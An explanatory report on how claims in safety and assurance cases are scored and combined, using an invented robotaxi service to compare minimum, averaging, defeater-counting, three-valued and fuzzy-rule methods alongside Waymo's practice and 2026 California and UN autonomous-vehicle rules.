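# Scoring the claims in a safety argument and combining the scores into an overall judgement

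## What is a safety argument, and what does a score on it measure?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling, offshore oil platforms and some medical devices. More recently the practice has spread to driverless vehicles, and interest is growing in using it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Much of the literature on scoring uses the broader term "assurance case", which also covers other properties, such as security.

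Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following set rules for product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Safety cases grew out of this criticism, and they require the reader to assume the system is unsafe and the developer to argue that it is safe.

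The argument must also concern outcomes. Testing a system with the best available methods is part of the process, and a safety case must explain why that testing gives grounds for believing that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, sees the explicit argument as the main novelty of this approach. He contrasts it with DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but contains no explicit rationale for its methods.

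The developer normally writes the case. A reviewer inside or outside the company then checks it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, uses it to decide whether to build, license or deploy the system. Sometimes one body both reviews the case and makes the decision. Under rules that California finalised in April 2026, companies must submit a safety case to get a permit for autonomous vehicles, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates the substance of the case itself, with outside technical help if it wants any (*California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, a 2026 client note from the law firm Covington). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a safety case as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout the life of the driving system. The department asks manufacturers to describe how their evidence supports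 the case, but does not ask for all of the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. An assessor in that position judges the data through the manufacturer's description of it.

Other countries are moving the same way. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety-case approach. Under a United Nations treaty notice (2026), countries have six months to object before the draft regulation formally counts as adopted.

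### The parts of the argument

Nobody can test the statement "this service is safe" directly. A safety case therefore breaks that statement, the top claim, into smaller sub-claims that are easier to check. Each sub-claim supports the claim above it, its parent claim, and may have sub-claims of its own. The lowest claims, called leaf claims, rest directly on evidence such as test results, inspection records or failure statistics. A branch is a sub-claim and everything beneath it.

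An argument step is the inference from a set of sub-claims to their parent claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, gives an example from software testing. Three sub-claims support the parent claim that a test process is sound: the method for judging whether each test passed is reliable, the test procedure is correct, and the software under test is the software that will run. All three could be true and the parent still false if something else can invalidate a test. The step therefore needs a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the inference to be sound. Here, the side-claim is that the three sub-claims cover every threat to the test process. A side-claim needs evidence like any other claim. In safety work, the most familiar side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete.

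With its side-claim established, the step can be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the parent must be too. Otherwise it is inductive, and the sub-claims only make the parent more credible. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive in the end, because doubts then "have nowhere to hide". Current practice is looser. An inductive step adds its own doubt, which an assessor will miss if they look only at the sub-claims when scoring the step.

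The structure looks roughly like an upside-down tree, but Rushby points out that one sub-claim or item of evidence can support several argument steps. If the same simulator produced the evidence for two branches, a flaw in the simulator weakens both.

Two notations for drawing such trees are widely used. In the Goal Structuring Notation, which came from the University of York, claims are called "goals", argument steps "strategies" and references to evidence "solutions". Its rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018). The Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, from the British firm Adelard, has much the same elements under plainer names and puts more emphasis on the written justification for each step.

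### A robotaxi service

The rest of the discussion uses a single invented example with invented numbers. A company wants to run a robotaxi service in one district of a city. Its top claim is that the service is acceptably safe there, which the company defines as fewer than one injury crash per million miles. Three branches support the claim. An assessor has read the case and given each branch a confidence. Confidence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence.

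| Branch | Claim | Typical evidence | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving hazards | The software copes safely with the district's traffic, pedestrians and road layouts | Simulation, track tests, road tests | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Vehicle faults | Failures of brakes, sensors or computers do not leave a vehicle in a dangerous state | Fault-injection tests, maintenance records | 0.85 | 0.15 |
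| Remote operations | Staff at a distance give correct help in time when a vehicle cannot cope alone | Measured signal delays, training records | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The division is roughly realistic, since California now requires a safety case to cover hardware, software and operations, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

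The step from the three branches to the top claim needs a side-claim that no injury can come from anything outside them. But someone could break into the fleet's computers and steer the cars, and none of the three branches deals with this. This is a defeater, a specific reason to think that a claim, an inference or an item of evidence might be wrong. The company must answer it, perhaps by adding a fourth branch on cybersecurity. The assessor has not yet put a number on the side-claim.

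### Risk, confidence and completeness

Suppose the robotaxi case comes back from review with "0.9" written on the cover. That figure could mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

A score might describe the risk that the system poses. Risk depends on how often harm occurs and how bad it is, not on anybody's opinion. In their sketch of a safety case for an AI system, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. For the robotaxis, the corresponding quantity is injury crashes per million miles.

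The score might instead describe the assessor's confidence that a claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat confidence in a claim X as a subjective probability, P(X), which is the assessor's own estimate of how likely X is to be true. They stress that this is a judgement, preferably one that several people reach by consensus, and not a measured frequency. It also differs from the "90% confidence" of a statistical confidence interval, which describes how often intervals produced by the same procedure would contain the true value over many repetitions.

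The failure rate is different from an assessor's confidence that it is below a limit. Let λ be the true number of injury crashes per million miles and x the limit, which is 1 in the example. "The failure rate is below x" is the claim λ < x, which is either true or false of the cars. "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below x" is the statement P(λ < x) = 0.9, which describes the assessor's belief given the evidence they have seen. It does not mean that nine in ten trips end safely.

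λ and the assessor's confidence change for different reasons. A software update that makes the cars brake earlier may lower λ, even if nobody notices. Another month of crash-free test driving with the same software raises the assessor's confidence but doesn't change λ.

Confidence also leaves out how bad things are if the claim is false. Suppose two assessors both put a probability of 0.9 on a rate of 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. The first puts the remaining 0.1 on a rate of 2, and the second puts it on a rate of 50. Both will report a confidence of 0.9 that the rate is below 1. But the first should expect an average rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65, while the second should expect 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.45, more than five times the limit. Confidence also depends on the limit chosen, so readers need to know the exact claim to interpret the figure. If the company had claimed only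 a rate below 3, the first assessor's confidence would rise from 0.9 to 1 with no change in the cars, the evidence or the assessor's beliefs.

Bloomfield and Rushby draw the same distinction by where the probability appears. In some nuclear cases, the top claim itself contains a probability, such as that of a protection system failing when needed. They call the treatment of such figures internal assessment, and assessors use established theories to carry the figures from one claim to the next. In other cases, the top claim contains no probability ("the system is correct"), and a probability instead expresses how strongly someone believes it, which they call external assessment. They allow that one case could use both. Chance in the world, such as how many sensors fail on a trip, would go inside the claims, and uncertainty about whether the evidence is conclusive would stay outside. The robotaxi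 case uses both, since its top claim contains a rate and the assessor has some degree of confidence in that claim.

Finally, a score could measure whether the paperwork is complete. The regulation that the California DMV adopted in 2026 lists fourteen elements that the description of a safety case must address, though some apply only to driverless operation. They include cybersecurity, maintenance and remote operations. For remote operations, the manufacturer must give the average and maximum signal delay between the vehicle and the remote assistant. The robotaxi company could score fourteen out of fourteen even if the delays it reported were so long that help usually arrived too late.

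*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), recommends keeping similar matters in separate arguments. In its example of an insulin pump, the risk argument deals with each hazard to the patient. A confidence argument gives reasons to believe, among other things, that the list of hazards is complete and correct. Where a case needs one, a conformance argument shows that the developer has met the requirements of a standard, but the group holds that this never makes a compelling case by itself. A full file of paperwork is not quite the same as conformance, but it too is only a weak reason to raise one's confidence, even though missing paperwork is a good reason to lower it.

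From here on, "confidence" always has the second of these meanings, the assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true.

### Why people want scores

Readers differ over what phrases such as "I am fairly sure" mean, so an assessor who writes one beside each branch of the argument may be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the planning of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently and the misunderstanding contributed to a major strategic failure. They also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on risk figures over the engineers' worries, as a reason not to assume that numbers are automatically safer than words.

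Scores can also help find weak branches. Doubt about remote operations is twice the doubt about driving hazards, which suggests that the company should look at remote operations first. The best place to spend money, though, also depends on what each improvement would cost and how much it would change confidence in the top claim. If the company has drafted two arguments for the same top claim, one based mainly on simulation and the other on road testing, an assessor can use scores to compare how much support each gives and find where the difference arises.

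Industry also needs different levels of rigour for different risks. From most to least demanding, aircraft software has levels A to E, programmable electronic systems have safety integrity levels 4 to 1, and cars have a similar scale from D to A. A fault in a robotaxi's brake controller can kill, while a fault in the screen that shows passengers their route probably cannot, so it would be wasteful to demand equal evidence for both. Engineers can use a numerical estimate of confidence to justify how far they relax the evidence for the screen.

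The decision to deploy depends on what counts as acceptable. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group asks that a case state this both for the system's performance and for confidence in that performance. For the robotaxis, this means setting a maximum tolerable crash rate and a minimum tolerable confidence that the true rate is below it. Regulators have mostly not supplied these figures. In California, the testing must satisfy the DMV that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", and Covington notes that the regulation does not define the phrase. The draft UN framework described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does not prescribe a single performance metric either. Someone still has to set the thresholds, and stating them as numbers at least lets others see what they are.

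How much an assessment relies on the score depends on what the assessors have checked beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby say assessors should first examine the logic of the argument and the suitability of the evidence, then search for defeaters, and only then assign probabilities to whatever doubt remains. They observe that most other methods check the logic only informally, so assessors using those methods have to rely partly or largely on the score to decide whether the argument is any good.

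To get a figure for the whole robotaxi case, an assessor first scores the leaf claims, for example by deciding how much confidence a set of delay measurements warrants in the claim that remote help arrives in time. The assessor then combines the scores, first within each branch and then across the branches, to turn 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 into a score for the top claim. That score depends on the aggregation rule, which computes a parent claim's score from the scores beneath it, and on how the branches affect one another.

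## How are claims rated without using probabilities, and how are the ratings combined?

The assessor of the robotaxi case gave each branch a confidence between 0 and 1. Many assessors can tell good support from poor support but can't say whether good support means 0.9 or 0.97, so they instead give a rating, which is a grade on an ordered scale and not a probability. The scale may be very simple. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) quotes Bloomfield and Bishop's 2010 remark that practitioners often take a pragmatic approach, such as "traffic lighting" the items of evidence in a diagram of the argument.

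Ratings such as green and amber are easy to give but awkward to combine. Probability theory has rules for combining 0.9 with 0.8 once the assessor knows how the two claims depend on each other, but no comparable theory determines the combined rating of a green claim and an amber one. The scheme's designer has to choose a rule, and that choice can decide whether a safety case passes.

### Waymo's scores for claims and evidence

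Waymo, which runs commercial robotaxi services in the United States, has a scheme that starts at the bottom of the argument. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how an assessor rates the support for each claim in two respects. Procedural support concerns whether the company has formally specified the process behind the claim, and implementation support concerns whether staff have applied it. The assessor also judges the status of each item of evidence, independently of the claims. The scheme has scoring tables for both claim support and evidence status.

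The invented robotaxi company claims that remote staff help a stuck vehicle in time. Procedural support for this claim could be a written procedure specifying where and how often engineers measure the signal delay, and what they do when it is too long. If the engineers then skipped the night-time measurements, implementation support would be poor. The opposite can happen too, when a careful team measures everything out of habit without a written procedure. With two scores, the company can see whether it needs to write a procedure or follow the one it has. It also makes sense to judge the evidence separately, because several claims may cite the same measurement report, and whether that report is still a draft doesn't depend on which claim cites it.

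Schnelle and colleagues consider the support for claims individually and "in aggregate". They describe the approach as "not conclusive on its own", and the company mainly uses it internally to decide what to improve. The version they presented at an SAE congress in Detroit in April 2026 has the same limits.

The scores are meant as a starting point for a wider exercise that Waymo calls a Case Credibility Assessment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) divides this assessment into two pillars, the credibility of the argument and the credibility of the evidence, and a surrounding check on implementation. The assessor judges the argument from the top down, asking whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together establish the overall goal without fallacies. The assessor judges the evidence from the bottom up, asking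 how rigorous the engineering and the management of the process were and whether the analysis covers everything it needs to. The implementation check uses internal audits and experience from the road to show whether the company does what its safety case describes, and the results feed back into the case.

For example, Waymo's collision-avoidance tests compare its driving software with a computer model of a human driver. The acceptance criterion is that the software does at least as well as the model across set groups of scenarios and road users. The safety case then needs sub-claims that this criterion is reasonable and that the tests give credible evidence that the software meets it. The tests cover only conflicts in which the Waymo vehicle responds to someone else's action, so even a perfect result would not show how often the vehicle starts a conflict itself. Coverage therefore needs its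 own assessment.

In 2023 Waymo wrote its claims in ordinary language and set them out in tables, without a tree diagram. Each row had a cell for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where the author had to name an alternative and explain why the company rejected it. Favarò and colleagues added these columns because critics had warned that safety cases encourage people to collect only favourable evidence.

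Bottom-up scores don't reveal missing claims, because a missing claim gets no score. The argument pillar is meant to fill this gap. Before the robotaxi company added anything about hacking, every claim in its case could have earned full marks. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) suggests one way to look for such omissions. In its three-stage method, the assessor traces the argument back to safety cases that others have already reviewed, and evaluates the quality of the evidence in a separate process.

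Waymo uses judgement to combine its results into a final decision, at least as Favarò and colleagues described the process in 2023. Before a deployment, the company compares its safety indicators with stated targets, and a missed target delays approval. A good result elsewhere does not automatically cancel the miss. Engineers and safety professionals also weigh the results of the various methods, discuss how strong each one is, and reach a conclusion.

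The industry has started to standardise this kind of review. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025), a guide from an industry consortium called the AVSC, offers principles, criteria and examples for judging whether evidence supports the claims in a safety case. It aims to make assessments structured and repeatable. A month later, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies, from creating claims to managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies consistently. Waymo reported that the programme followed all of the AVSC guidance and satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

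The audit is useful evidence about Waymo's process. In the terms of Waymo's own scheme, the auditors checked procedural and implementation support for the claim that Waymo manages and assesses its safety case properly. They did not rate the claim that the cars are safe, which is a separate question because a company could run an excellent assessment and learn from it that its case is weak.

### Minimum, average and share

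Suppose the robotaxi company adds a fourth branch, on cybersecurity. An assessor rates each branch 0 for no support, 1 for weak support, 2 for mostly supported or 3 for fully supported. Driving hazards, vehicle faults and remote operations each get 3. Cybersecurity gets 0 because the company has written the claim but has no evidence for it yet.

The minimum of these ratings is 0, the average is (3 + 3 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 2.25, and three of the four branches (75%) have full support. On the average alone, the case looks better than "mostly supported", even though nobody has shown that a stranger can't take control of the cars.

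The top claim needs all four branches to hold, since an injury from any of them counts. That favours using the minimum, which stays at 0 as long as cybersecurity does, however good the evidence about driving is. An average lets strength in one branch offset weakness in another, so it can hide a serious flaw. Offsetting makes sense when several items of evidence bear on the same claim and a good one can make up for a poor one, but much less sense when the argument needs every part.

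However, the minimum discards a lot of information. Ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 0 get the same score as four zeros, so a company could do months of good work on three branches without changing its score. The minimum also doesn't reflect how small doubts add up. A case with one branch at 2 and a case with twenty branches at 2 both score 2, even though the second has many more places where something could be wrong.

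One remedy is to publish the individual ratings beside the minimum. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) recommends this for safety tests of AI agents, which it scores on reconstructability, roughly how far a reader can rebuild the agent's decisions from the test records. The evaluator reports all the scores for each decision, along with the lowest, and the reader judges whether the evidence is adequate. For the robotaxis, "minimum 0; ratings 3, 3, 3, 0" is hardly longer than "0" and shows which rating is low.

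Another problem with averaging grades is that the assessor has to treat the steps between them as equal, while an ordered scale shows only which of two grades is better, not by how much. For example, going from 0 to 1 on cybersecurity might mean hiring a team and running the first tests, while going from 2 to 3 might mean finishing a report.

The assumption can change which of two cases scores higher. Suppose a rival company's four branches all get 2. If someone relabels the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 2, 4 and 5, their order stays the same, and the only change is that the last step is treated as smaller than the others.

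| Case | Ratings | Minimum | Average, labels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average, labels 0, 2, 4, 5 | Share fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 75% |
| Rival | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0% |

Replacing the original labels with the new ones moves the higher average from the first company to the rival, although the evidence is the same. The minimum and the share of fully supported branches depend only on the order of the labels, so the change doesn't affect how the companies compare on either measure. But the rival has the higher minimum, while the first company has the larger share of fully supported branches. An assessor who avoids the false precision of averaging therefore still has to decide which of these two measures matters more.

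Averages and shares also depend on how the author divides up the argument. If the first company splits driving hazards into five narrower claims, each of which gets 3, the case has eight branches, seven of them perfect. The average rises from 2.25 to 2.625 and the share from 75% to 87.5%, even though the cars and the evidence haven't changed and the minimum is still 0.

### What to do with claims nobody can check

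A company that reports the share of its claims that are supported could raise that share by leaving awkward claims out of the total. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) addresses this problem for the output of AI systems. An evaluator checks the evidence for each important claim in an answer and scores the claim 2 if the evidence fully supports it, 1 if it partially does and 0 if it doesn't at all. A claim whose evidence the evaluator can't assess gets a U, and a claim with no evidence attached goes in a separate category. The main figure is the number of 2s divided by the total number of claims, including those the evaluator couldn't check.

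The same arithmetic would work for a safety case. Suppose the robotaxi case has 20 leaf claims, and the assessor finds 12 fully supported, 2 partially supported and 1 unsupported. Another 3 have evidence that the assessor can't evaluate, and the last 2 cite no evidence. The main figure is 12/20, or 60%. If the company counted only the 15 claims that the assessor could evaluate, it could advertise 12/15, or 80%. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* permits that second figure only alongside the coverage, which is the share of claims the assessor could evaluate (here 15/20, or 75%). Because the main figure counts all 20 claims, the company can't raise it by withholding evidence. This would matter in places like California, where the regulator sees a description of the evidence but not necessarily the evidence itself.

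A claim with partial support still adds no more to the share than a claim with none. Every claim also counts equally, so a trivial claim about the passenger display can offset one about the brakes.

### Weights and negative grades

Assessors can try to repair that last fault with weights. A weighted average multiplies each branch's rating by its weight, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the weights. Suppose cybersecurity has weight 3 and the other branches have weight 1 each. The first company's score becomes (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 1.5, down from 2.25. The score falls below 1 only if cybersecurity has more than six times the weight of each other branch, or over two-thirds of the total. If the top claim fails whenever cybersecurity fails, no finite weight can represent that dependence. The weights also need to be justified, and an assessor who picks them after seeing the ratings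 can steer the result.

Such a calculation starts with the evidence and works up through the argument steps to the first claim. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), a review of research on security arguments, notes that Yamamoto evaluated a system's architecture this way. A weighted average can also use a scale with negative grades, for instance from −2 to 2, so that evidence against a claim gets a lower grade than missing evidence. On the 0 to 3 scale, a successful break-in during testing and having no tests at all might both get 0. With negative grades, the break-in gets −2 and having no tests gets 0.

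The distinction is useful, but averaging sub-claim ratings can erase it in the rating of the claim above them. Two sub-claims rated 2 and −2 average to 0, and so do two sub-claims that nobody knows anything about. Three branches rated 2 and one rated −2 average to 1, which is a favourable score even though testers have already broken into the cars.

### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, list the defeaters for a claim and count how many the developer has eliminated by showing them to be false. They don't use grades. Their method rests on the idea that people gain grounds for believing something as they eliminate reasons to doubt it, which goes back to Francis Bacon and, in its modern form, to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. If the developer has eliminated i of n known defeaters, Cohen calls i/n the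 "Baconian probability" of the claim.

Despite the name, this is not an ordinary probability, and i/n is not an ordinary fraction. A score of 2/4 means that two of four doubts remain, so it can't be reduced to 1/2, which would mean that one of two doubts remains. A score of 0/4 means that nobody has yet removed any of the doubts, not that the claim is false.

Goodenough and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself. For the claim that remote staff help in time, a rebutting defeater might be that calls from a certain tunnel always arrive late. An undercutting defeater gives a condition under which the claim might be false even if everything offered in its support is true. For example, a fast signal may not guarantee a fast answer from the staff. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence or another premise. An example would be that the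 delay measurements came from a network the company no longer uses.

The worked example is a small program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, one that makes the program fail every time the faulty statement runs. A single test runs successfully through blocks 1, 2 and 4. There are four rebutting defeaters, one for each block, and the test eliminates three, so the score is 3/4. The only undercutting defeater is that the inference from successful runs to error-free blocks might be invalid. The definition of an egregious error rules this out, so the score is 1/1. Three undermining defeaters remain open: the method for judging the test may be wrong, the results may belong to another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be mistaken. The score for these is 0/3. In total, four of the eight defeaters are eliminated, so the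 claim scores 4/8.

To score a parent claim, the assessor pools all the defeaters beneath it and counts each one once. Suppose the driving-hazards branch scores 4/6, the vehicle-faults branch scores 3/5, and the step that joins them adds one unresolved defeater, that the list of hazards is incomplete. If the branches share no defeaters, the parent claim scores 7/12. If both branches include the same unresolved doubt about the simulator, the assessor counts it once and the score is 7/11. If all five vehicle-fault defeaters also appear among the six for driving hazards, and the three eliminated ones are among the four eliminated there, the score is 4/7. Few other rating schemes deal so directly with shared evidence. Software can do the counting, and fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a tool that labels each claim in the diagram with such a pair of numbers, for example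 15/29.

Goodenough and colleagues use the four-block program to argue that counting is more informative than probability. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of an egregious error, the probability that there is none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996, before any testing. The test raises it only to 0.999, but it raises the count of eliminated rebutting defeaters from 0/4 to 3/4, which they consider a better picture of what the test achieved. The count does describe the work done better, but it omits that errors were very unlikely to begin with, which matters to someone deciding whether to run the program. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people want to know how likely a top claim such as "the system is safe" is to be true. They propose moving the probability into the claim, as in "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then counting the doubts about that claim.

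They also acknowledge that simple counting gives a far-fetched defeater the same weight as a probable one. In the robotaxi case, "the simulator models rain badly" and "the test report has the wrong date" would each count as one. Extra evidence may also have no effect. If 15,000 successful tests eliminate a defeater, another 15,000 don't change the score.

The scores also can't be compared between arguments that are built differently. In the program example, the author could have argued over the two possible paths through the code instead of the four blocks. The same test covers one path, so the score would be 1/2 instead of 3/4, even though one part of the program is untested in both versions. Thinking of more doubts can also lower the score. An assessor who adds a ninth doubt about the program lowers it from 4/8 to 4/9, while one who thinks of only three doubts, all easy to eliminate, would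 report 3/3. A high score can therefore come from a thorough developer or from a lazy search for doubts, and the reader has to see the list of doubts to know which.

When a doubt turns out to be justified, Goodenough and colleagues allow either fixing the system or narrowing the claim. If help does arrive late in the tunnel, the company could improve the signal, or it could keep its cars out of the tunnel and say so in the top claim.

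### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object to numbers for another reason. A figure of 0.8 may come from thousands of tests or from a guess, and its source is lost once it enters a calculation. The group, most of whom work at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, therefore use only three values. They rate a claim as true or false if there is strong knowledge to show it, and as uncertain otherwise.

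Knowledge about a leaf claim counts as strong only if it meets all four of their criteria:

- Direction: the evidence points consistently one way, there is enough of it, it is representative, and someone has actively looked for evidence to the contrary.
- Interpretation: the meaning of the evidence is clear and uncontroversial, and someone has tried to uncover biases and hidden assumptions.
- Source: the people behind the evidence are trustworthy and have no conflict of interest, or a trusted outsider has verified it.
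- Method: the methods are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have examined them and found them suitable.

A robotaxi company that runs its own tests would find the source criterion hard to meet, because it has an interest in the outcome. An outside party would have to verify the results.

A claim that isn't supported by strong knowledge may still enter the argument as an assumption if somebody can control whether it holds or detect when it fails. The company may not have strong knowledge that it will never rain heavily on its cars, but it can watch the forecast and recall them. If nobody can do either, the assessor marks the claim uncertain or breaks it down further.

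The value of each parent claim then follows logically from the values of its sub-claims. If a parent needs all its sub-claims to be true, one false sub-claim makes it false. If none is false but at least one is uncertain, the parent is uncertain. Hafver and colleagues add a rule for the side-claim, the condition that must hold for the argument step to be sound. If the side-claim is true, the parent takes the value its sub-claims give it, but if the side-claim is uncertain or false, the parent is uncertain regardless of its sub-claims.

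| Result of the sub-claims | Side-claim true | Side-claim uncertain | Side-claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| False | False | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Treating the side-claim as one more sub-claim would change the result to "false" throughout the right-hand column, and also where a false sub-claim meets an uncertain side-claim. For example, if the company's list of hazards turned out to be incomplete, an ordinary "and" would make the top claim false. "Uncertain" is the right rating in that case, because an incomplete list shows only that the argument fails to establish that the cars are safe, not that they are dangerous.

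The bottom-left cell is more doubtful, because false sub-claims make the parent claim false only when the step works in both directions. For example, if the sub-claim that the signal delay never exceeds a fifth of a second proves false, help might still arrive in time. Hafver and colleagues themselves cite Bloomfield and Rushby's point that "false" does not generally carry up from a sub-claim to its parent. An assessor who uses the table therefore needs a side-claim strong enough to justify the step in both directions.

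Hafver and colleagues try the method on a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs of structures. The top claim is that the tool does as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The direct evidence is a test in which the tool found cracks in a set of images about as often as experts did in the same images, and the knowledge behind that result is strong. Inferring the top claim from this result also requires the side-claim that experts perform as well with images as they would on site. The defeater for this side-claim is that experts might generally find more cracks when they can inspect the real surface. Nobody has settled whether they do, so the side-claim is uncertain, and the top claim is therefore uncertain too, however good the test score. The analysis also shows that the developer should next compare experts on site with experts looking at pictures.

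Hafver and colleagues conclude from these rules that any uncertain claim or defeater makes the top claim uncertain. This holds when every part of the argument is necessary. If either of two independent lines of argument would be enough, the usual three-valued rule for "or" makes the parent claim true when one of them is true, even if the other is uncertain.

The drawback is that this method gives every remaining doubt the same rating. The robotaxi case with no cybersecurity evidence is rated uncertain, and so is a case whose only gap is a small disagreement over how to read one test. Hafver and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody should accept an argument that still has uncertainties, so any doubt is a reason to keep working. That may be good advice for a research prototype. But a regulator who must decide about a large fleet by a fixed date will hardly ever see a case without uncertain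 claims, and will want to know which uncertain claims matter most.

Hafver and colleagues do show how to turn their rule into a calculation, which an assessor could use to find out which uncertainty has the most influence by changing the inputs. If 0.5 stands for complete ignorance, A for the result of the sub-claims and B for the side-claim, then the probability of the parent C is P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B)). With P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.8, this gives 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82. However, they warn against the formula because it brings back the false precision they wanted to remove. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

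### Words with a rule for each argument step

Diemert and Weber (2025) introduced Certus, a small programming language for annotating an assurance case. The assessor describes belief in each leaf claim or item of evidence with a word, and writes a rule for each claim above that combines the ratings below it. The project's website, *Certus*, lists nine built-in levels of belief. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes them as running from "reject", for a claim that is surely false, to "certain", for one that is surely true.

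Each word stands for a fuzzy set, which, unlike an ordinary set, can contain something to a degree between 0 and 1. On a scale of belief, a point fairly near the top might belong to "high" to degree 0.8 and to "very high" to degree 0.3. Neighbouring words can therefore overlap, as they do in speech, and an assessor does not have to choose an exact point where "high" stops. Assessors who prefer numbers can enter the degrees of membership directly.

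The rules can use comparisons, logical operators, minimum and maximum, or separate cases for different situations. Ready-made rules include #MIN, which gives the parent claim the lowest belief among its sub-claims, and #FUSE, which gives roughly their average. An assessor might use #FUSE where three test campaigns all address the same claim about braking, and #MIN where the top claim needs all four branches. A rule with cases can express conditions that a single average or minimum for the whole tree cannot. For example, it could set belief in the top claim to "low" if belief in cybersecurity is below "high", and otherwise to the lowest belief among the other branches.

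The ready-made rules still have their old weaknesses. #FUSE gives each word a whole number and averages the numbers, which again assumes equal distances between the grades. If the nine levels count as 1 to 9, three branches at "certain" and one at "reject" average (9 + 9 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 7, two levels from the top. #MIN would give "reject", six levels lower, so a reviewer has to examine the rules as carefully as the ratings. Writing and defending a rule for every step also takes effort.

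Because the rules are executable, the ratings can be updated automatically when new information arrives. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, a dissertation on the method, describes how an assessor can make belief depend on whether certain evidence is available or on the current value of a performance indicator. In the robotaxi case, belief in timely remote help could drop to "low" whenever the average signal delay over the past week exceeded a limit. This suits a safety case that the company must keep up to date for as long as the cars are on the road, because with fixed ratings somebody would have to notice the change and redo the assessment.

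People can still interpret the same verbal rating differently. Overlapping grades would not have much helped the officials who read "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs unless they had agreed where each grade lay on the scale. Certus lets its users record such an agreement, but somebody still has to choose the shape of each fuzzy set. A rating of "high" also does not indicate how often claims with that rating turn out to be true. A regulator who requires at least, say, 0.95 confidence that the crash rate is below the limit cannot tell from the word "high" whether the company has reached that level.

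## How is a piece of evidence turned into a degree of confidence in one claim?

A regulator who asks for at least 0.95 confidence needs a case with a probability on each leaf claim, and the assessor must derive those probabilities from test reports, inspection records and similar documents. Each probability belongs to a claim rather than a document, because one document can support different claims to different degrees. The robotaxi company's report on signal delays may strongly support the claim that signals reached the remote staff within a fifth of a second at the places measured. It gives much weaker support to the claim that staff help in time, and none to the claim that the list of hazards is complete.

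Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, judge evidence only against a stated claim. They ask whether this type of evidence can support the claim, whether this particular item can, and whether the item is trustworthy. If the claim is that software always produces a required output, tests show that it does so in the cases tried, but those cases may not trigger every output. Mathematical analysis can cover all inputs, but it relies on an accurate model of the software and hardware. If the claim is that a detailed design correctly captures an earlier specification, Hawkins and Kelly give testing no role, because running the program does not compare the design with the specification.

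Evidence of a suitable type can still fail to support a particular claim, for example if reviewers read the wrong version of the code. It can also be relevant but untrustworthy, for example if a faulty tool reports passes for tests that failed.

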